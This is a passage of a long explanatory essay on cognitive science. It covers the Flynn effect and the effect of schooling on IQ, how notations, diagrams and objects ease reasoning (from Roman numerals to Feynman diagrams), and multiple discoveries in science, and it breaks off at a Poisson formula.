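To use a theory of jet engines, an engineer has to reason about turbines that nobody has built yet. Scores on the tests that psychologists use to measure this kind of abstract thinking rose steeply for most of the twentieth century, a rise called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. If people developed abstract thinking in much the same way wherever they grew up, it should have changed little in a century.

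### How researchers measure the rise

An IQ score compares a person's performance on a test with that of a representative sample who took the same test. The test's makers set the sample's average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. An average of 100 therefore doesn't show whether people do better than their grandparents did. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find that out.

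Researchers can measure the rise in test scores by giving the same people an old test and a new one. Suppose a group averages 100 on a test with this year's norms and 106 on one with norms from 20 years ago. The group is average for today but would have been above average then, so scores have risen by 6 points in 20 years. In 1984 Flynn used 73 American studies of this kind to calculate a gain of nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. The method can mislead because a new version of a test may also have easier or harder questions.

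Researchers can also give the same test to successive generations. Conscription is useful for this because in some countries most young men take the same test at about the same age. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's matrices between 1952 and 1982. The weakness of this method is that the kinds of people who take the test may change.

Giangrande and colleagues used both methods on 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three versions of a standard test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about 3 points for each decade of birth and dropped when a newer version replaced an older one, as expected if the old norms had become too lenient.

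*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) gives the broadest estimate, combining 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people, from 1909 to 2013. Scores rose by 2.8 points per decade on full test batteries, 4.1 on fluid tests such as Raven's and 2.1 on crystallised tests such as vocabulary. At 2.8 points per decade, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, near the usual threshold for diagnosing an intellectual disability. Intellectual disability plainly did not affect half the population of 1909, so the tests must measure something narrower than people's ability to manage their lives.

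### Matrices, rabbits and white bears

A typical matrix item is a grid of nine cells with the last one empty:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| circle, 1 line | square, 2 lines | triangle, 3 lines |
| square, 1 line | triangle, 2 lines | circle, 3 lines |
| triangle, 1 line | circle, 2 lines | ? |

In the real test these are drawings, and the test-taker chooses the missing one from several options. Each row has one of each shape, and the number of lines inside the shape increases from left to right, so the answer is a square with three lines. Someone looking for the closest match to the neighbouring cells would choose a circle with three lines. To get the right answer, people have to treat shape and number as separate variables, assume that each follows a rule, and ignore anything the drawings remind them of. These steps require little knowledge, but they could all be habits.

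Flynn thought that modern life had taught people these habits. Feng (2021) explains in a student essay, *Smarter yes, Smarter no*, that Flynn believed earlier generations had applied their intelligence to concrete, everyday situations. His best-known example is the question "What do dogs and rabbits have in common?" A person in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, which is less useful to a hunter but comes naturally to anyone who has learned to classify things scientifically. Flynn argued that schools, office jobs and popular science had also made people more willing to reason about hypothetical cases.

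His evidence of how people thought before this change came from Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who interviewed villagers in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. Luria showed them drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which one did not belong. Many who could not read refused to leave out the log, because the saw and hatchet would be useless without it. Luria also told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Villagers with even a little schooling usually gave the answers Luria was looking for.

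The interviews are weak evidence that schooling made the difference. The villagers with some education were often younger and active in the new collective farms, so much else in their lives had changed too. The government was also taking over land at the time, so villagers had good reason to be careful about what they told educated strangers. And the man who would not discuss unseen bears was reasoning quite well, though he would not accept Luria's premises as a starting point. He held that people should not speak about things they have not seen, noted that he had not seen these bears, and concluded that he should not speak about them.

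A later experiment by Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris supports this interpretation. Unschooled adults solved such problems much better when the problems were about an imaginary world. If a change in wording was enough to improve their answers, they must already have been able to make the inference. They may have needed school only to learn when strangers expect them to make it.

### Three reasons why scores might rise

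Flynn thinks scores rose because people learned to think more abstractly. If he is right, part of what psychologists call fluid ability is a product of culture, and Heyes's idea of a cognitive gadget would extend from reading to reasoning. People might instead have learned how to take tests, by working quickly, guessing when stuck and looking for the kind of pattern that examiners like. That is also cultural learning, but it would explain very little about physics or engineering. Or better food and less disease might have made people's brains healthier, which would fit the idea of a general intellect that grows by itself in good conditions. Culture would still have contributed, but through farming and medicine rather than by teaching people how to think.

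Feng is right that explanations such as nutrition also ultimately involve accumulated culture, but counting them as evidence for the cultural view makes that view too easy to confirm, because almost any change within a century can be traced to culture in some way. Better nutrition does not bear on the dispute over human competence, which is about whether people learn their ways of thinking from others.

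### How a small cause could have a large effect

Gains this large looked impossible to some researchers because twin studies had found that genes account for most of the differences in adult IQ within a generation, which seemed to leave too little room for the environment. In 2001 William Dickens and Flynn proposed an explanation. A child who finds reasoning slightly easier than others do reads more, joins harder classes and later takes a more demanding job, all of which improves her reasoning further. Her whole advantage shows up as genetic in twin studies, although much of it came through her environment. A change in society could start the same process for everyone at once, and people would also benefit from having more capable classmates and colleagues.

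The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that better teaching raises a pupil's score by 3 points. Each point she gains leads her to choose more demanding activities, which add another 0.4 of a point. Each point that the people around her gain also adds 0.4 of a point to her own score. If she alone had the better teaching, her total gain x would be

x = 3 + 0.4x, so x = 3/0.6 = 5.

If everyone had it, the people around her would gain x as well:

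x = 3 + 0.4x + 0.4x, so x = 3/0.2 = 15.

The same teaching raises scores three times as much when everyone receives it. If both figures were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the gain would be 3/0.1, or 30 points. A model this sensitive can reproduce almost any rise in scores. The model removes the theoretical objection to a large environmental effect, but researchers would have to measure the feedback to show that it caused the Flynn effect. The model works equally well whether schooling or school meals started the rise.

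### What an extra year of school does

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but high scorers also tend to stay in school longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined three kinds of study that try to separate cause from effect, covering over 600,000 people in total.

| Method | Gain per year of education |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores when young but stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 points |
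| Compare people before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 points |
| Compare children of nearly the same age who were born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points |

Changes in the law give the most convincing evidence, because pupils did not choose the extra schooling. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different districts at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a benefit of 3.7 points per extra year, based on data from more than 100,000 men who took the army's test at about 19. The effect of such laws persisted in people tested around the age of 70.

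The largest estimate is less secure. It assumes that scores would have kept rising with age at the same rate across the cut-off date, and nobody seems to have checked whether the advantage lasts into adulthood. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* is about a different problem, which affects the smallest estimate. A single test measures ability imperfectly, so people with equal early scores do not necessarily have equal ability. Suppose future university students are 10 points ahead of others in ability at 18, and the test has a reliability of 0.8. Adjusting for test results removes only 8 of the 10 points. The other 2 will look like an effect of university, even if university had no effect. The estimated benefit of higher education shrinks when researchers allow for this.

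Schooling raised scores on fluid tests as well as on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. In the studies of changes in the law, fluid scores rose by 2.3 points per year of schooling. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used the age cut-off with 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and also found gains in fluid ability and working memory. These results weaken Pietschnig and Voracek's conclusion, drawn three years before the meta-analysis on schooling, that better education could not explain the large rise on fluid tests. They reached this conclusion partly because they expected education to act mainly on crystallised tests.

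Schooling could therefore account for a good part of the Flynn effect. If people stayed in school six years longer on average than their great-grandparents, and each year added 2 points, they would score 12 points higher. That is less than half of the rise over the century, but better teaching might add more. This calculation works only if the tenth year of school raises scores as much as the fourth, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no good study that had tested this.

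It is also unclear what pupils gain. In the studies of the age cut-off, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic, and by 3.8 on other tests, so the benefit extends beyond what is taught but is smaller there. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used data on Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70, and found that the effect of education was better explained as a gain in particular skills than as a gain in *g*. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests several routes from schooling to better reasoning scores, including better strategies, more skill at taking tests and changes in the brain. A study that records only years of school and final scores cannot distinguish between these routes.

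### Children who have not been to school

Almost everyone in these studies had been to school for several years. For *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (2025), Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, tested children who had never been to school. Executive function, or executive control, is the mental self-control in Heyes's starter kit. Psychologists have usually assumed that it develops in much the same way everywhere.

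The team tested 76 British children, 73 Tsimane children in Bolivia whose schooling was limited, and 134 children from the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, of whom 70 went to good schools and 64 had no schooling. In one task, children sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, and then by another, such as shape. Nearly all British children over five could switch. Among children over ten, all the British children switched, as did 40 of the 41 schooled Kunene children, but 7 of the 20 unschooled Kunene children kept sorting by the first feature.

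The children also had to repeat lists of unrelated words. More than a third of the British children managed more than four, compared with 7 of the 207 others. Most children without good schooling could not repeat the words in reverse order at all, even after up to four explanations.

The Kunene children are the most useful comparison, because the schooled and unschooled groups came from the same closely related peoples. Schooling was associated with a large difference in how well children switched rules and reversed lists. The two groups differed little in how many words they could repeat in the original order, and both were more than a word behind British children of the same age. Something other than schooling must explain that gap, perhaps years of games and conversations at home that resemble school exercises. The Kunene children were also not assigned to school at random, so the families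 of schooled and unschooled children may have differed in other ways. Kroupin and colleagues accept that the causal role of schooling is still unconfirmed.

Poor nutrition or stress could also lower scores, but it is hard to believe that these children's brains were developing so slowly. Ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which few British five-year-olds could do. In another study, mostly unschooled Himba adults from the same region did better than Western adults on a different test of flexible thinking. The unschooled children evidently have self-control and can change their plans, but many lack practice in following an arbitrary rule about cards or words only because an adult has asked them to.

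That skill is narrower than abstract thought, but mathematics depends on it. A pupil told to let x be any number must also work with a rule unconnected to her life.

### Do the scores mean the same thing in each generation?

To treat higher scores as greater ability, researchers have to assume measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability would get equal scores whenever they were born. A vocabulary test violates this assumption if some of its words have gone out of use, because young people will then do worse than older people of equal verbal ability. A matrix test violates it if one generation has learned at school to look for rules in rows.

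In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of data from different generations and found that measurement invariance failed in all of them. The gains across tests did not follow the pattern that a rise in the underlying abilities alone would have produced. This is a serious problem for the view that the Flynn effect is a simple increase in intelligence. It fits Flynn's own explanation better, since people who have learned new habits of thought should find some kinds of question easier without having improved at everything. But people who had merely learned how to take tests would produce the same failure, so the result does not favour Flynn's explanation over test-taking skill.

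Researchers also dispute whether the gains are in *g*. In the earlier worked example, vocabulary had a loading of 0.8 on *g* and copying patterns with blocks had a loading of 0.5. If *g* alone had risen, vocabulary should have gained 8 points for every 5 on blocks. Among the Louisville children, block-pattern scores rose from one generation to the next, but vocabulary scores did not clearly rise. Giangrande and colleagues found that gains on 8 of 11 subtests were out of proportion to the subtests' loadings on *g*. However, their model with a single general factor fitted the data poorly, so the exact size of these discrepancies is uncertain.

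Pietschnig and Voracek also concluded that the gains were not in *g*, but this conclusion depends largely on their classing crystallised tests as the best measures of *g* and fluid tests as the worst. Many psychologists regard Raven's matrices, a fluid test, as one of the best measures of *g*. If fluid tests were ranked highest, the same figures would suggest that the gains were in *g*.

Some researchers call gains that do not follow *g* "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that the effects of brain injuries do not follow *g* either, and nobody calls those hollow. They are right that a skill can be real and valuable without being general. But the Louisville results fit Flynn's account imperfectly, because the largest gain between generations was in Coding, which tests how quickly children can copy symbols that stand for numbers. Coding demands speed and concentration much more than classification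 or hypothetical reasoning.

### Health, guessing and the reversal

Better health probably explains some of the rise. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but only 0.21 during the Second World War, which may reflect wartime hunger and stress, although they did not test this. Infants, who have not been to school, have also gained. Less lead in petrol and paint may have added 4 or 5 points in the United States since the 1970s. But adults gained more than children on fluid tests. This fits longer education better, because most of the benefit of better health in infancy should already be visible in childhood.

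People also guess more readily on multiple-choice tests than they used to. This has raised scores, but substantial gains remain after researchers correct for guessing, and scores were already rising before multiple-choice tests became common.

More recently, scores in several countries have stopped rising or begun to fall. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes declines among conscripts in Denmark, Finland and Norway that began between the 1990s and the early 2000s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a synthesis that found falling scores in 13 countries on four continents. Some researchers suggested a genetic cause, namely that people with lower scores were having more children.

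In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea with the scores of over 700,000 Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until about the birth year 1975 and then fell. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so changes in which families have the most children, or in who moves to Norway, cannot explain differences between them. Younger brothers tend to score slightly lower in any period, but that could not produce a rise followed by a fall. This is very strong evidence that the environment caused both trends in Norway, but it does not identify what in the environment changed.

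Young Norwegians' health is unlikely to have worsened enough to lower their scores. Scores fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary, possibly because people now calculate with digital tools and the test's words are out of date. If so, people have really lost some of a learned skill, arithmetic, but the fall in vocabulary scores is a fault of the test. A recent analysis of the Norwegian army's test attributes the changes partly to the test itself.

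The newest results are mixed. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports falling fluid scores on tests that met the requirement of invariance, so an outdated test is unlikely to explain the fall. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria kept rising between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. This could mean that people are specialising more, developing some abilities at the expense of others.

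### How much of abstract thinking is learned?

Henrich and Muthukrishna write that cultural evolution "rewrote our brains' software" and count schools among the institutions that pass on these new ways of thinking. The studies of school laws support a moderate version of this claim. Schooling improves performance on reasoning problems that schools do not teach, and the effect lasts for decades. This would not happen if general intellect developed fully without instruction.

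But schooling works quickly, which suggests that pupils already have much of the ability it requires. Luria's villagers changed their answers after a short education, and the unschooled adults in the later experiment needed only a different story. They seem to have learned to apply reasoning they already had to subjects they would once have considered pointless. Reversing a list of words looks more like a new skill, since repeated explanations did not help. An entirely cultural account of abstract thinking would also have to explain who first reasoned about unseen cases, before there were schools to teach it.

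## Whether notations and diagrams do part of the thinking

Much of what schools teach is how to work on paper, such as lining up numbers in columns, sketching triangles and writing x for an unknown quantity. These columns, sketches and symbols are external representations, which are notations, diagrams or objects outside the head that carry information people use in thinking. If they do more than record thoughts, people without them should be unable to reach some conclusions.

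### One game in four forms

Two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and each digit can be chosen only once. The first to hold three digits that add to 15 wins. Suppose your opponent has 2 and 8, you have 5, and it is your turn. Is it safe to take 4?

It isn't. With 4 and 5 you threaten to take 6, so your opponent takes it first. She now has 2, 6 and 8, so she can win with either 7 (2 + 6 + 7) or 1 (6 + 8 + 1), and you can take only one of them.

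Now write the digits in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |

When the digits 1 to 9 are arranged in a magic square, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three digits do. Taking turns to pick digits until someone has three that add up to 15 is therefore the same game as noughts and crosses. Suppose your opponent has two opposite corners and you have the centre. If you take a third corner, she takes the fourth and has two open lines, a trap that many children know.

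Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving*, gave 80 students one of four versions of this game. One used digits and one used circles joined by lines, as in noughts and crosses. In the other two, three circles won if they shared a shape in one version or a colour in the other. A computer opened with an even digit, or the equivalent corner, and students could avoid losing only by taking 5 and then an odd digit. They had up to 50 games to get ten draws in a row. The version with lines was easiest, colours came next, and shapes and digits were hardest.

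The students seem to have planned very little and chosen whichever moves the display made attractive. The centre circle was the right first move, and it was attractive because it had the most lines through it. Students with digits preferred large ones, presumably because these reach 15 sooner, but this did not help them. Those with colours or shapes preferred the circles with the most marks, which was right for the first move and wrong for the second. When Zhang made the computer open with 5, the same preference became right for both moves. Colours and shapes were then about as easy as lines, and only the digits remained harder. A form may therefore make a problem easy by drawing attention to the right move, without the player understanding why it is right.

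Students already knew noughts and crosses. Zhang thinks this mattered little, because the unfamiliar colours and shapes were just as easy in the second experiment. But everyone found that experiment fairly easy, so an advantage from familiarity might not have shown. *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* reports that the form of a game also affects what players learn. Players with a better version learned faster and found more general strategies.

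### Multiplying 23 by 14

Arithmetic shows the same effect in a notation that people use every day. With ordinary numerals, the steps are:

1. 4 × 3 = 12. Write 2 and carry 1.
2. 4 × 2 = 8, and the carried 1 makes 9. The first row is 92.
3. 1 × 3 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2. Write these one place to the left, so the second row is 230.
4. Add the rows to get 322.

In Roman numerals the problem is XXIII times XIIII, if we write four as IIII, as in the table of numerals in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*. The steps are:

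1. Multiply each of the five symbols in one number by each of the five in the other. X times X is C, X times I is X, and I times I is I.
2. Collect the results: 2 Cs, 11 Xs and 12 Is.
3. Exchange ten Is for an X, which makes 12 Xs, and ten of those for a C. The answer is CCCXXII.

| | Ordinary numerals | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in this problem | 4 | 25 |
| Products to memorise | 36, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 | 10, for the symbols V, X, L and C |
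| Symbols to add up at the end | 5 | 25 |
| What shows the size of each part | Its column | The symbol itself |

The Roman method requires less memorised knowledge, and it is easier to see why it works. III is made of three strokes, while the shape of 3 doesn't show its value. People who use ordinary numerals have to learn more beforehand, but they then have far less to do. They also don't have to think about tens and hundreds at every step. When they multiply 23 by 14, they can multiply the 2 by the 1 and write 2 in the hundreds column, where it stands for two hundred.

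Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, compare number systems by how each one represents quantities, what base it uses and how much of the information is outside the head. The comparison is a little unfair to the Romans, who calculated mainly by moving counters on a board and used numerals to write down the result. The board's columns gave them the benefit of place value long before Europeans used it in written numerals.

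A patient person can multiply 23 by 14 with either set of numerals, so the example shows that one notation takes less effort, but not that it allows thoughts the other doesn't. Effort still matters a great deal in longer calculations, because people make mistakes and give up.

### Why a diagram saves work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. The digit game and noughts and crosses are only informationally equivalent.

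To find out where the difference comes from, Larkin and Simon modelled how a solver would work through a pulley problem. Two weights hang from ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find how much heavier the second weight must be to balance the first. The solution takes seven simple steps. If the first weight is 1, the rope it hangs from carries 1 on each side of its pulley, so the rope holding up that pulley carries 2, and so on until the second weight comes out as 5. When the problem was a list of sentences, the model had to search the list for the facts each step needed, and it checked 138 items in total. In a diagram, the facts for each step are next to one another, so the model never had more than two neighbouring places to look.

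Their second example was a geometry proof about two triangles formed by lines that cross between two parallels. The written problem does not mention most of the angles and sides the proof requires. A program had to add 78 facts about points, segments and angles before the proof could go through, while the theorems of geometry added only 10. Someone who draws the figure can get most of those 78 facts by looking at it.

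Larkin and Simon assume that looking takes practically no effort. They did not measure this, and it is true only of people who know what to look for. They acknowledge this when they suggest that physics students who "refuse to draw diagrams" may never have learned the rules for drawing conclusions from them. Similarly, a chess expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only empty squares. The diagrams also left the reasoning itself unchanged. The pulley problem took the same seven inferences as sentences and as a diagram, and the diagram saved the work of finding the facts to reason from.

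### Rules built into objects

Objects can also save people from having to remember rules. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people rearrange three objects of different sizes among three places. In their version there were three rules:

- Move one object at a time.
- Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
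- Take only the largest object from any place.

Eighteen students each solved the puzzle with three sets of objects. With oranges on plates, they had to memorise all three rules. With rings on poles, they did not need the last rule, because the largest ring was on top and the others could not come off before it. With full cups of coffee, they did not need the second rule either, because a small cup on top of a larger one would have spilled the coffee.

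The oranges were hardest and the coffee was easiest, although the difference between rings and coffee was too small to be reliable. Every mistake broke a rule that the student had memorised rather than one built into the objects. Students got the smallest cup to its final place first, which is an efficient way to solve the puzzle, in 16 of the 18 games with coffee but only 11 of the games with oranges. Yet afterwards few could state the rules they had followed with the coffee, just as the French students improved the wheel without understanding it better.

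The coffee example also shows how difficult it is to separate what is in an object from what is in the head. A student could have put the small cup on top and spilled the coffee, but she did not because she was playing a waitress and knew that waitresses should not do that.

In another experiment, 36 students had to memorise all three rules, but the puzzle used different properties to represent the objects and their places. The puzzle was easier when at least one of these was a position than when both were sizes or colours. This may partly explain why columns work so well in arithmetic, though the experiment did not test arithmetic.

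### Measuring the saving

Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, tried to measure how much effort an object can save someone solving a problem. They used the Soma cube, a puzzle with seven wooden or plastic pieces that fit together into a cube three units wide. The puzzle has 240 solutions, and people find it manageable. It can also be written as a logical formula, with a variable for each possible position of each piece. The formula has over 150,000 conditions, and nobody could solve it by reasoning about them directly. Kardeş and colleagues propose a "Principle of Materiality", which is that giving a logical problem a physical form can change which possibilities a solver has to search.

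Their measure is the effective branching factor, b, which is roughly the number of options that a search tries at each step. If a program considers N positions in total while placing the seven pieces, b is the number for which

1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N.

A search covers 1,093 positions when b = 3 and 127 when b = 2, so even a small reduction in b saves a lot of work.

The first program put pieces anywhere they would fit. Later programs added restrictions that imitate handling the real puzzle. One built the cube in layers from the bottom, as people tend to do because of gravity. Another rejected any arrangement with a hole of one or two units, because every piece fills at least three. A third stored partial arrangements that had led to many solutions, much as an experienced player might remember them. Rejecting holes and using stored arrangements saved the most work.

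This makes the idea precise, but all the solvers were programs, so the study does not show how much the pieces help people. The formula is also an unusually bad alternative, since someone without the pieces could draw them. One of the most effective strategies relied more on a stored list of promising arrangements than on the material. Somebody has to search for these arrangements first, and the programs that stored more of them needed more preparation. Inherited knowledge has the same advantage, because one person's long search can save everyone else from repeating it.

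### People without words for numbers

In all these puzzles, a better form made the task easier, but the task was already possible without it. Studies of people who have no words for exact numbers provide stronger evidence that symbols make some thoughts possible.

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, are the best-known example. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that they could match two or three batteries with the same number of objects, but could only approximate larger numbers. Four years later Michael Frank and colleagues found that the Pirahã have no word for exactly one. As the researchers took spools of thread away from a row of ten, people began to use the supposed word for "one" when six were left. They could match larger rows almost perfectly when they could see the spools, but made mistakes when the spools were hidden or when they had to lay out the matching row at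 a right angle. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for remembering and comparing quantities, and that people can recognise an exact match without them.

This last conclusion is in dispute. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the simplest task in 2012 and found that the Pirahã made mistakes even when everything was in view. They suggested that people in the village Frank's team visited already had some practice with invented number words. But all three teams found that the Pirahã had difficulty when they had to remember a quantity. In another experiment by Frank and colleagues, Americans had the same difficulty and fell back on approximation when they had to repeat speech during these tasks, which kept them from using words to count. The Americans had known how to count since childhood, so upbringing cannot explain why they did worse.

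The Pirahã might never have needed exact numbers, but the four deaf Nicaraguan adults studied by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) had jobs, handled money and lived among people who counted. They had never learned a sign language and communicated in gestures of their own. They held up fingers to show quantities, but above three they were often slightly wrong, and they did not reliably match larger sets. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did well, so a lack of schooling does not explain the errors.

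Four people is a very small sample, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that general intellect lets people invent whatever they need. These adults had fingers to count on and good reasons to count, yet in decades they had not worked out a counting system. They still managed their lives well, so most everyday reasoning evidently does not depend on exact numbers.

People can also think with symbols that are not words. Some children in India learn arithmetic on an abacus and then practise without it, by imagining the beads. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) found that repeating speech disrupted these children's sums much less than it disrupted those of untrained people. The children seemed to picture each column as a separate object, and they could keep only three or four columns in mind, about as many objects as people can usually remember by sight. Barner and colleagues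 later ran a three-year randomised trial with 204 schoolchildren. Those who learned the mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the others, but their working memory did not improve, so the technique had helped their arithmetic without making them more capable in general.

### Feynman diagrams

Physicists had a similar experience with a new kind of drawing. To calculate how electrons and light affect each other, they had to add up a series of increasingly complicated possibilities. In 1948 Richard Feynman showed some of them how to draw each possibility, using lines for particles and points where lines meet for interactions. In the simplest diagram of two electrons repelling each other, they exchange one photon, a particle of light. Each extra photon adds two points and makes a diagram's contribution to the total roughly a hundred times smaller. A physicist can therefore draw all the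 diagrams with a given number of points, translate each into an equation by fixed rules, and move on to more points only if the answer needs to be more precise.

Feynman's diagrams baffled most of his first audience. Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had developed the same theory without diagrams, and Schwinger had already used his version to calculate the first correction to the electron's magnetism. That correction needs only one diagram. The second needs 7, the third 72 and the fourth 891. Someone could perhaps have calculated these without drawing them, since the equations contain the same information, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would have kept track of 891 terms without something that did the diagrams' job. Even with the diagrams, the first published figure for the second correction, from 1950, was wrong, and nobody corrected it until 1957.

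In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser traced how the method spread. Freeman Dyson had published clear rules in 1949, but most early users learned from someone who already used the diagrams, often a young physicist who had worked with Dyson in Princeton. Soviet physicists could read the papers but had little contact with these people, and they took up the diagrams more slowly. Larkin and Simon's theory would predict this, because a diagram is of little use without learned habits for reading it. Physicists also put the diagrams to different uses. Some used them for nuclear forces, even though the original reason for drawing them no longer applied, because these forces are so strong that adding more points to a diagram does not make its contribution smaller.

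### Is the notebook part of the mind?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can literally be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas his friend Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers maintain that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as Inga did. They argue that we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would count it as thinking inside the head. They also cite Tetris players, who turn falling shapes on the screen to see whether they will fit. Turning a shape with the button takes about a third of a second, while imagining the turn takes a second.

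Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that thinking may depend on an object that is not part of the thinking. Breathing, for example, depends on air in the room that is not part of the lungs. The experiments on puzzles cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect people to do better with good tools, wherever they draw the boundary of the mind.

The choice matters more for Heyes's theory of cognitive gadgets. Baggs and colleagues, who would count an abacus as part of a gadget, object that she overlooks material culture. The mental abacus partly supports Heyes. Trained children can calculate without beads, so what they have learned must be in their heads, as it is with reading. But they learned it from beads, and they can imagine only a few columns, far fewer than a real abacus can have. The objection is stronger for Feynman diagrams, because nobody can hold 891 of them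 in mind. A theory that described only the physicist's mental habits would leave out most of what makes the calculation possible.

Including the objects would also help Heyes respond to Brown's argument that mental mechanisms are harder to improve than an archer's bow. Notations are more like the bow, because anyone can see them on the page, change a symbol and find out whether the calculation becomes shorter. If part of the gadget is outside the head, that part can evolve quickly even if the rest cannot.

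### The first person to use a notation

Those who credit a general intellect object that somebody had to invent each notation without already having it. The inventor of place value, for example, cannot have needed the notation to think of it, so the idea must have come first.

This is correct, so notations cannot be the whole explanation of how people succeed in new domains. But inventing a notation usually takes much less understanding than people can later reach by using it. A herder can cut one notch in a stick for each sheep without any idea of multiplication, and somebody who has a stick full of notches may think of grouping them. Counting boards provided a model for written columns. Somebody has to notice something for themselves at each stage, but no one person has to get all the way from counting sheep to algebra. The four Nicaraguans suggest that even the early steps are difficult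 for someone who has nobody to share a notation with. Feynman had no earlier diagrams to learn from when he devised his own, but he already had calculus, a notation for it, and a problem that other physicists had been working on for nearly 20 years.

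## Whether new ideas come from individuals or from the common stock

Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga solved that problem separately, and Tomonaga began in wartime Japan with hardly any news of physicists' work elsewhere. When two or more people or teams make the same discovery independently, sociologists call it a multiple discovery, or a multiple. If most discoveries are multiples, shared ideas probably matter more than the person who happens to combine them. But even this multiple includes something that one person contributed, the diagrams for which Feynman is famous.

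### Lists of multiples

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. In an example that Kelly (2010) quotes, at least six men claimed to have thought independently of applying electricity to railways, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

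By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which different people make the same discovery independently. He noticed that people had repeatedly described this pattern since the early nineteenth century, so the idea was itself a multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He also suspected that many discoveries made by one person would have been multiples if other scientists had not dropped their own work when they heard the news. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite multiples as evidence that the ideas circulating in a society matter more than individual geniuses.

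Their examples include natural selection. Darwin and Wallace had both read Charles Lyell, whose geology gave the Earth a history long enough for slow changes to add up, and Thomas Malthus, who argued in his essay on population that people multiply faster than their food supply. Both had also collected animals in the tropics and seen similar but distinct species on neighbouring islands, Darwin in the Galápagos and Wallace in the Malay Archipelago. From there the argument is short. Living things produce more young than can survive, and the young differ from one another and pass on some of these differences. Those with helpful differences leave more descendants, so over many generations the species changes. Darwin worked this out after reading Malthus in 1838 but did not publish it. Wallace remembered Malthus during a fever in 1858, wrote an essay within days and posted it to Darwin.

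What the two men had in common helps explain why the theory appeared when it did, but not why it came to them in particular. Thousands of educated people had read Lyell and Malthus, and plenty of naturalists had visited tropical islands. The zoologist Thomas Huxley later recalled that his reaction to the theory was "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!"

### What chance would produce

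In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton investigated whether chance could produce the pattern of multiples on these lists. Suppose that 100 scientists could make a certain discovery in the next ten years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. On average, one of them will succeed. But the chance that all 100 will fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. When many people each have a small chance, the number of independent discoverers, k, follows a Poisson distribution:

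P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

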